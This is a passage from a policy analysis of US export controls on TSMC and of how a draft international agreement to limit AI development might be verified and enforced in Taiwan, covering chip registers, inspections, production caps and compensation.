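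BIS has been stricter with some companies. It fined the German engineering company Bosch $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*). In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that monetary penalties in export cases were eighteen times their level under the Biden administration. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, pending bills could raise fines further. If TSMC were fined half the value of its sales, as Bosch was, it would pay $250 million for $500 million of sales.

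The American AI industry's dependence on TSMC explains why Washington would not impose a ban like ZTE's on the company, since that would close the factories that supply Nvidia, but not why Washington would forgo a fine. Even a $1 billion fine would equal only about three days of TSMC's 2025 revenue, and the company would have paid it and kept supplying chips.

Dependence could still have had an indirect effect. TSMC had promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona only a month before the Reuters report, and the Trump administration spent the rest of the year negotiating with Taiwan over chips. American officials may have wanted to avoid spoiling the talks, or may have found it more useful to leave the fine undecided than to collect it. No public document shows whether either was a motive.

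There are also ordinary legal reasons for the delay. The Huawei rule applies when an exporter knows of Huawei's involvement or ignores strong signs of it, and TSMC maintains that it has not knowingly supplied the company since September 2020. TSMC also reported the problem and cooperated, which usually reduces a penalty. Such cases are also slow. The American disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in April 2023 for sales to Huawei that had ended 19 months earlier, and Bosch's penalty came about two years after its last sales. BIS normally has five years to bring a case, so it could still fine TSMC in 2029. Until then, the lack of a fine is weak evidence that its chips protect TSMC from American law.

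### A licence for Nanjing, one year at a time

TSMC also runs a factory in Nanjing, China, that makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips and brings in a few per cent of the company's revenue. The rules of October 2022 restricted the supply of American equipment to advanced factories in China, including foreign-owned ones. Washington exempted the Nanjing factory for a year, renewed the exemption, and in 2024 gave it open-ended permission to receive American machines and parts without a separate licence for each shipment.

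In September 2025, TSMC disclosed that the United States was withdrawing this permission at the end of the year. On January 1, 2026, TSMC announced it had received an annual licence instead. BIS had said it intended to let foreign-owned factories in China keep running, but not expand or move to newer processes.

Of the three hypothetical threats against Taiwan, refusing an equipment licence seemed the most effective, and the Nanjing licence already gives Washington a real version of it. Washington can stop the Nanjing factory from growing, and could in time stop it from operating, without affecting the factories in Taiwan that make American AI chips. TSMC must apply for permission every year and accepted this without visible retaliation, but Nanjing is a small plant making older chips, so the company had little reason to fight. A yearly licence for its main factories in Taiwan would give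 Washington much more power over TSMC and would meet far more resistance.

### Taiwan adds its own controls

Until 2025, Taiwan mostly left it to the United States to keep Taiwanese chips from Huawei. In June 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities added Huawei and SMIC to their own list of restricted buyers, among about 600 organisations from China, Russia, Iran and other countries. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to export strategic high-tech goods to them.

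The listing changed little for TSMC, because American rules already barred it from supplying chips to Huawei. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials, equipment and factory-building expertise to China's chip industry. Some of what they sell contains no American technology, so the foreign direct product rule doesn't cover it and the United States needs Taiwan's help to restrict it.

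Taipei has since considered going much further. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that Taiwan might restrict AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China as part of its trade talks with the United States. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, quotes an expert who accuses Taiwan's government of offering its chip industry as a "certificate of loyalty". Following its tariff deal with Washington, Taiwan has also sought prison sentences for people who illegally export AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

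If Bloomberg was right about the trade talks, Washington was bargaining for AI-related restrictions in Taiwan's own law and Taipei was willing to consider them. This weakens the argument that Taiwan's chip dominance leaves the United States without leverage over it on AI. But Taiwan's government had its own reasons to want such restrictions. China threatens to invade the island, and Huawei and SMIC serve Chinese industry and, according to American officials, the Chinese military.

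### The rules in force in late 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19 also covers AI chips after they leave the factory. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres linked into a single system count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos to customers are exempt.

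BIS also required licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS now puts pressure on governments as well as companies, threatening governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing.

| Rule | Effect on chips made in Taiwan | Since |
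|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Licence needed for almost any chip if Huawei is involved | 2020 |
| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Licence needed for sales to China, and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | October 2022, widened in November 2023 |
| Taiwan's list of restricted buyers | Taiwanese permit needed for strategic goods going to Huawei, SMIC and others | June 2025 |
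| Annual licence for Nanjing | TSMC's plant there may receive American equipment | January 2026 |
| Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips | Possible sales to China, but only by way of the United States | January 2026 |
| Foundry customer checks | Chips at about 16 nm or below presumed to be AI chips, with few ways for Chinese designers to clear them | January 2025, tightened in November 2026 |
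| Data-centre and five-country licences | Control over where finished AI chips go and whom they serve | November 2026 |

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, but it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A processor that TSMC makes for a buyer in Brazil therefore stays under American jurisdiction.

Suppose a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing asks TSMC to make a 7-nanometre processor. The controls on advanced chips apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), which summarises guidance from May. TSMC must presume that the processor is an AI chip, can't rely on its own tests to show otherwise, and must refuse the order unless the customer gets a licence. TSMC can accept a phone processor from MediaTek for the same production line, because BIS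 has approved MediaTek as a designer.

### Why TSMC and Taipei went along

TSMC had more to lose by defying BIS than by obeying it. Defiance would put at risk its access to American tools and software, along with the customers who provide about three-quarters of its revenue. When it complied in 2020, it lost one large customer but replaced the lost business almost at once. The AI boom has since left it short of capacity, and American companies would like to buy any 3- or 5-nanometre wafers that Chinese companies can't have.

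American chip designers also gained, because Huawei's Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's and its phone chips competed with Qualcomm's and Apple's. Nobody with influence over TSMC's factories had much reason to refuse Washington's request to drop Huawei's orders. Huawei was a rival to TSMC's best customers, and Taiwan's government was glad to see a hostile government's leading technology company weakened.

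The record since 2020 shows that Washington can use Taiwan's factories against a third country when TSMC, its American customers and Taiwan's government all benefit or lose little. It is much weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a limit that would harm any of them. BIS has never asked TSMC to leave advanced capacity unused, for example.

The diverted chips also show that TSMC's compliance doesn't guarantee that the controls work. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, but Huawei still obtained TSMC's chips. The American government has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, but those companies can still get it.

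### Where the interests part

TSMC loses more from the controls when its factories have spare capacity. In 2023, when demand for phones and computers was weak, it had spare capacity at 7 nanometres, and orders from China were worth more to it than they are at 3 nanometres today. The new rule could bring this problem back because it applies to processes at 16 nanometres and below. AI companies want the newest processes and are unlikely to buy the older capacity that Chinese designers leave behind. TSMC's Nanjing factory may be affected most, since 16 nanometres is its newest process and many of its natural customers are Chinese.

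Washington's policy changes are a bigger problem. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a processor that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits, and in July it said it would grant them. In November, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule extending restrictions to companies owned by those on the Entity List, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.

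The conditions for selling H200s to China put American buyers first. An exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from them. It may ship to China no more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave from the United States, and shipments to China directly from abroad still face a presumption of denial. An H200 that TSMC makes for a Chinese buyer therefore has to pass through the United States, where it can become subject to the 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed the day before the rule took effect.

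Under the rules of January and November 2026, a Chinese company can apply to buy an H200, but a Chinese designer cannot have TSMC make a much weaker AI chip. This is an odd way to limit China's computing power, because a given amount of computing is equally useful whoever designed the chip. It makes more sense as a way to keep China buying from Nvidia and prevent it from building up a rival. BIS's stated purpose of preserving American leadership in AI covers both aims.

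This suits TSMC, which makes the chips either way, but it weakens any later claim that Taiwan should turn away customers for the sake of safety. If Taiwan lost Chinese orders under one rule and Washington then sold better chips to China, Taipei would want stronger assurances before accepting another rule. Other countries would have the same complaint. Belfield, whom Ansari cites, sees the chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. Such a regime would have less support if its main sponsor sold the restricted chips whenever trade talks went well, just as nuclear non-proliferation would if its main sponsor sold reprocessing plants on those terms.

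Beijing may reduce Washington's leverage through TSMC by having Chinese companies stop using the foundry first. *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry was weighing a ban on using foreign foundries, together with controls on advanced AI models, training data and foreign takeovers.

By October the ministry's ideas had become proposed regulations. They cover foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Controls on chip design could work much like a ban on foreign foundries, because a company that wants TSMC to make its chip has to send the design to Taiwan. The final rules may be narrower, since a strict ban would leave Chinese AI companies with fewer and worse processors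 for years. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, and it makes advanced chips in smaller numbers and at lower yields than TSMC.

BIS's November rule has made that choice easier for Beijing. A Chinese designer that can no longer use TSMC's advanced processes loses nothing more if its own government also forbids it to use them. Such a ban would send more orders to SMIC, which needs the production experience, and would leave Washington with less to threaten. China is in the position of Hirschman's dependent country, which works steadily to reduce its dependence.

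If Chinese designers stopped using TSMC altogether, the United States would still control the American-designed processors TSMC makes, which are most of the world's AI chips, wherever the buyers were. But Washington doesn't strictly need Taiwan's help to control those chips, since it can give orders directly to Nvidia and AMD.

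## Enforcing an international AI agreement on Taiwan itself

American export controls bar TSMC from supplying certain customers but don't limit how many chips it makes for everyone else. An international agreement to limit AI would put Taiwan's factories, server makers and data centres under common rules, and probably under inspection. No government has proposed such an agreement, but researchers have drafted several.

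### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the treaty. The draft is still a good guide to what Taiwan might face, because it covers chips in detail and the commentary discusses Taiwan by name.

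Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin. They would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval. Within 120 days, members would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites where inspectors could monitor its use.

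An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinated inspections.

The rules on chip production would affect Taiwan most. Inspectors would monitor a chip from the time a factory began making its processor or memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, until someone installed it at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly world output at a level that let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Members could usually buy AI chips from one another, but every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the whole council's consent.

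Most other proposals are less demanding. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, including this one, and found that seven include a register of chip locations and six track production, but only three provide for inspections inside chip factories and only two for production caps. They expect tracking to work today because so few factories can make AI chips, and they point out that governments could halt production if tracking failed. However, they assess only technical feasibility and leave out disputes over sovereignty, which are the first difficulty in Taiwan's case.

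*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why these proposals concentrate on chips. Hidden data centres are hard to find, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Most technology for checking compliance remotely needs years of development, but inspectors with physical access can often do the same job now. An agreement reached soon would therefore rely on inspectors inside Taiwanese factories or at their gates.

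### Taiwan's status under the draft

Under the draft, only members may own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them. Taiwan could not easily join, because Beijing would see a Taiwanese signature as a claim to statehood. The articles then leave two ways to classify Taiwan.

If Taiwan is not a member, members must normally refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, and it has no right to run the factories that supply their chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled several clauses, similarly forbids members to sell certain chemicals to non-members, including Taiwan, which cannot join.

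Alternatively, the agreement could treat Taiwan as part of China, as Beijing does, so that China's signature covers the island. Beijing would then be responsible for counting Taiwan's chips and admitting inspectors, which neither Taipei nor Washington would agree to.

Taiwan accepts IAEA nuclear inspections without being a member, and Scher and colleagues propose in their commentary that it follow an AI agreement in the same way, by declaring itself bound and opening its sites to inspectors. This looks legally workable. Taiwan treats everything nuclear on the island as American-supplied, and it could likewise agree to treat every AI chip made there as a product of American technology, which is already nearly true under the foreign direct product rule.

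The precedent is a weaker guide to what Beijing would accept. The IAEA had already been inspecting Taiwan for years when China joined in 1984, so China had to accept an existing arrangement. But it would help write an AI agreement and could veto any part of it.

Beijing has allowed Taiwan into some international bodies and kept it out of others. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but lost its invitation after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

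China would have a strong reason to be flexible about AI, since an agreement that did not cover most of the world's AI chips would protect nobody. It would probably accept a side agreement between the United States and Taiwan that avoided the word "state", but demand something in return.

The draft would also need a new article for places that follow the agreement without joining it. Members can raise disputes, approve the inspectors who visit them and attend review conferences. Without such an article, Taiwan would take on a member's duties but have none of these rights.

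### What the draft would give Beijing

Even if both sides agreed on how to handle Taiwan's status, several of the powers in the draft would endanger the island because China would hold them.

The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, so China would receive the data from TSMC's factories even if no Chinese inspector entered one. Sharing the numbers and destinations of chips would do little harm, but sharing yields and production methods could help SMIC. American inspectors would not be neutral either, because the US government owns 10 per cent of Intel.

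Inspectors from other countries, working for the technical body, would be easier for Taiwan to accept, and they could stay out of the most sensitive areas. Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 missile treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the exits of each other's former missile plants and could weigh or x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips as they left a packaging plant and report only the totals. But Beijing might not trust totals it could not check, particularly from an island that the United States protects.

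China's veto over equipment sales could do more lasting damage. TSMC constantly buys machines to expand and to introduce new processes, and Beijing could block these purchases one at a time without breaking any rule.

The most serious problem for Taiwan is the article on "Protective Actions". It would let members sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, as a last resort, to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Members would agree not to treat an action that followed the article's rules as aggression. The draft forbids using such actions as a pretext for taking territory, and the council would review each one. But the council decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself. Beijing could accuse Taiwan of hiding chips, attack its factories and claim that the agreement allowed it. Taipei would need a guarantee that nobody could act against the island without the whole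 council's consent, and Washington would presumably want one too.

Leaving would also hurt Taiwan more than any other member. A withdrawing member must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Taiwan would lose its main industry, whereas the loss for most countries would be some data centres.

Negotiators could change all of this, and Scher and colleagues offer their text only as an example. But the changes would have to reduce China's powers over Taiwan, and Beijing would have little reason to give up those powers without getting something in return.

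### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

Washington and Beijing are still far from negotiating over factories. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported in July that the two sides would discuss the risks from each other's most powerful models. The talks were also expected to cover the theft of intellectual property and the risks of openly released models, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026).

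US and Chinese economic officials held talks on September 20, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. They discussed a channel for sharing concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters the two sides had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive.

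The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two governments announced afterward that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Taiwan came up at the summit. ChinaTechNews' *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026) lists it, AI and trade as separate subjects on which the two sides still disagreed. Chips may have come up too, since Beijing has long objected to American export controls, but the announced results include no limits on chip production and no role for Taiwan's factories. Scher and colleagues attach a six-stage plan to their draft, with secure channels between officials in the second stage and negotiations over chip production beginning in the third.

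Taipei should worry more about how the talks were organised than about their modest results. The same officials were bargaining over trade and AI, and Trump had already called Taiwan's arms package a negotiating chip. In May, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. If Washington badly wanted China's signature on AI limits, Beijing might ask for concessions over Taiwan in return, such as fewer arms sales. Taiwan could then face both the limits and a weaker American commitment.

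### Four demands on Taiwan

An agreement could require Taiwan to keep a register of AI chips, host resident inspectors, cap or halt production, and limit training. The table pairs each demand with the American threat that seems to fit it best. The pairings are inferences, since no government has made these demands.

| Demand | Main cost to Taiwan | Threat that might back it | Effect of the threat on American chip supply |
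|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Paperwork and some loss of customers' privacy | Refused licence for new equipment | None at first, slower growth later |
| Resident inspectors | Exposure of trade secrets | Refused licence and delayed weapons | None at first, slower growth later |
| Cap or halt on AI chips | Large loss of exports | Limits on the memory that AI chips need | Fewer AI chips, but other chips could continue |
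| Limits on training in Taiwan | Outside control over Taiwanese AI | Refusal to sell American processors to the developer | None |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a register that gives every advanced chip a unique identity number and records each change of owner, with random sample checks. The work would be modest, at about 27,000 new entries a day if Taiwan packaged ten million AI chips a year. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer, but TSMC could give notice while the chips were still in packaging.

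Washington could build much of the register without Taiwan, because American companies design and sell most of the chips and know who buys them. Taiwan's count would mainly be used to check the companies' figures. The work would extend beyond TSMC to the Taiwanese factories that assemble and test Nvidia's 72-processor racks. A single rack exceeds the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, so these factories would also become declared sites.

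Resident inspectors would need to watch only some of TSMC's plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that most AI chips are made with versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The inspectors would compare the number of wafers entering a plant with the number of working chips leaving it.

To do this, they would need to know the yield. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each. If TSMC reported that 40 of the 60 worked when 42 did, it could hide 20,000 working chips a month, enough for 10,000 two-chip processors. The draft addresses this by treating faulty chips as working ones until inspectors have seen them destroyed. But anyone who counts the faulty chips also learns the yield, one of TSMC's most valuable secrets.

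Washington could make inspections easier for Taipei to accept by starting them in Arizona, where American law applies and TSMC makes similar chips. If inspectors worked there and at Intel's factories without leaking anything, Taipei would find it harder to argue that they could not work safely in Taiwan.

Taiwan's exports now depend so heavily on AI servers that a complete halt to AI chip production would probably push the island into recession. A cap might do much less damage. Buyers compete hard for AI chips, so TSMC could charge more for each one if supply shrank, although Nvidia and other chip designers would try to keep most of the extra profit. TSMC could also use some of the idle production lines to make phone and computer processors.

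Washington and Seoul could enforce a cap without shutting TSMC's factories by limiting deliveries of high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan. Large AI chips use this memory, but phone processors do not need it, and only three companies, two South Korean and one American, make it in quantity. Under such limits, TSMC could keep making other products but could not finish more large AI chips than the cap allowed. This would be coercion by denial, the method that worked best in the nuclear case. It would depend on South Korea's help and on control of Micron's large factories in Taiwan, and it would not limit AI chips that use other kinds of memory.

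Inspectors would still have to check that TSMC was not making forbidden chips. Ansari mentions electricity monitoring as a way to confirm that a chip factory has shut down. It would help little at a plant that kept making phone processors on the same lines.

The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which could hurt TSMC more than a cap would. Its position depends on introducing a new process every few years. If its research stopped while Intel and SMIC were allowed to catch up to existing processes, TSMC would gradually lose its lead, and Taiwan would lose much of its importance to the United States. Taipei would probably insist that competitors stop as well, but officials would have to decide whether a company that copies a five-year-old process is doing forbidden research.

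**Limits on training in Taiwan.** Taiwan earns far more from AI hardware than from AI models, so these limits would cost it little money, but they would still affect some of its companies. In March 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a language model, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, that it had trained on 120 H100 chips in about four weeks. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the training took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, slightly over the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

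Smaller projects would raise a harder political problem. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at any site that planned a run above 10^22 operations, and either could refuse permission. No Taiwanese government could easily give a Chinese official a veto over the island's AI research, let alone its military AI. Taiwan could avoid the inspectors by staying below 10^22, which 16 H100s reach in about a week, but it could then train only small models.

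Washington's best threat would be to stop American companies from selling processors to a developer that broke the limits, which would not interrupt American supplies. Taiwan's government could try to seize chips from TSMC's packaging lines instead, and a month's output might come to 800,000. But other governments would notice, because the chips would belong to American customers and running them would take about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

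### If the United States accepts the limits

If the United States joined a general halt, it would want fewer AI chips. No source tests how much this would reduce its dependence on Taiwan, so what follows is inference.

Under a cap that only allows owners to replace worn-out chips, they would need about five million new frontier AI chips a year if the world's 20 million or so each last four years. That is within the range of what TSMC's first Arizona factory could make if it made nothing else. Once the United States could package the chips, the factory might supply the American share of these replacements, and possibly all of them. Taiwan's control over new AI chips would then give it little protection from American pressure.

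A cap on world chip production would give Taipei a new reason to resist. Governments would have to decide which factories could keep producing, and Washington would be tempted to favour factories in Phoenix. Taiwan might accept a lower world total if it kept its share, but reject a cap that moved the remaining work to the United States.

The United States would still depend on Taiwan, however. The draft lets people keep using existing AI models, so demand for chips to run them could continue to grow, and the cap would have to limit it. Even under the strictest AI agreement, Apple and other companies would still need Taiwan's phone and computer processors. If Washington pressed too hard, Taiwan could delay those processors instead, though it would lose revenue from the part of its industry that the agreement did not restrict.

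A general halt would therefore make American threats over AI chips more believable, but a complete break with Taiwan would still be too damaging for the United States. Taiwan would also have little reason to complain of being singled out, because American companies would be giving up more than Taiwanese ones.

### If the United States exempts itself

Washington might instead support an agreement that restricts other countries while letting American companies keep training larger models. Unequal agreements can work, as Taiwan already accepts a nuclear agreement that bans it from enriching uranium but leaves the United States free to do so.

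With chips, however, the exemption would preserve the American dependence that makes enforcement difficult. If TSMC made more AI chips than its quota allowed and sold the extra ones to American companies, the United States would benefit from the breach and have little reason to punish it. An American president might also overlook other breaches, such as a secret data centre, to avoid a dispute with the country's main chip supplier.

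There is a precedent in nuclear nonproliferation. In the 1980s the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan and kept sending it aid, despite strong evidence that Pakistan was working on a bomb, because the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

If Washington excused Taiwan rather than use its leverage, it could do even more damage to an AI agreement. China, as a founding member, would regard the excess chips as a direct gain for its rival. It could respond by exceeding its own limits, and other governments would see that the rules did not apply to America's friends.

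### Paying Taiwan to comply

Compensation could avoid some of these problems, because the United States does not need a credible threat if Taiwan prefers the deal. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security and access to AI infrastructure. The main reward in Belfield's scheme is access to advanced chips, which a country could import only if an international agency had approved its AI regulation. That might persuade Brazil or Indonesia, but it is a weaker offer to Taiwan, which makes the chips. Taiwan would care more about weapons and reliable access to chipmaking machines and memory.

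Compensation could cover much of the cost of a cap. Suppose a cap cut TSMC's yearly sales by $60 billion but also saved the company $30 billion in expenses. Full compensation would then be $30 billion a year, which is less than the $36 billion in duty that the data-centre exemption spared American importers in the first half of 2026. Server makers and other suppliers would also want compensation, and the total would grow with the AI market.

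Under the draft, members of the Executive Council pay for the agreement's regular budget, so China might be asked to contribute. Taiwan's government would be wary of taking China's money, and China would be wary of paying a government it does not recognise. It would be simpler for the United States and other rich buyers to pay TSMC directly, perhaps by signing long-term contracts for the chips it could still make.

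Taiwan would have more trouble trusting a promise of security. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. An American court has also struck down the tariffs behind Taiwan's trade deal, and an American president has held back weapons meant for Taiwan while he bargained with Beijing. Taiwan would want Washington to deliver the arms, or at least have Congress write the payments into law, before TSMC shut down a production line.
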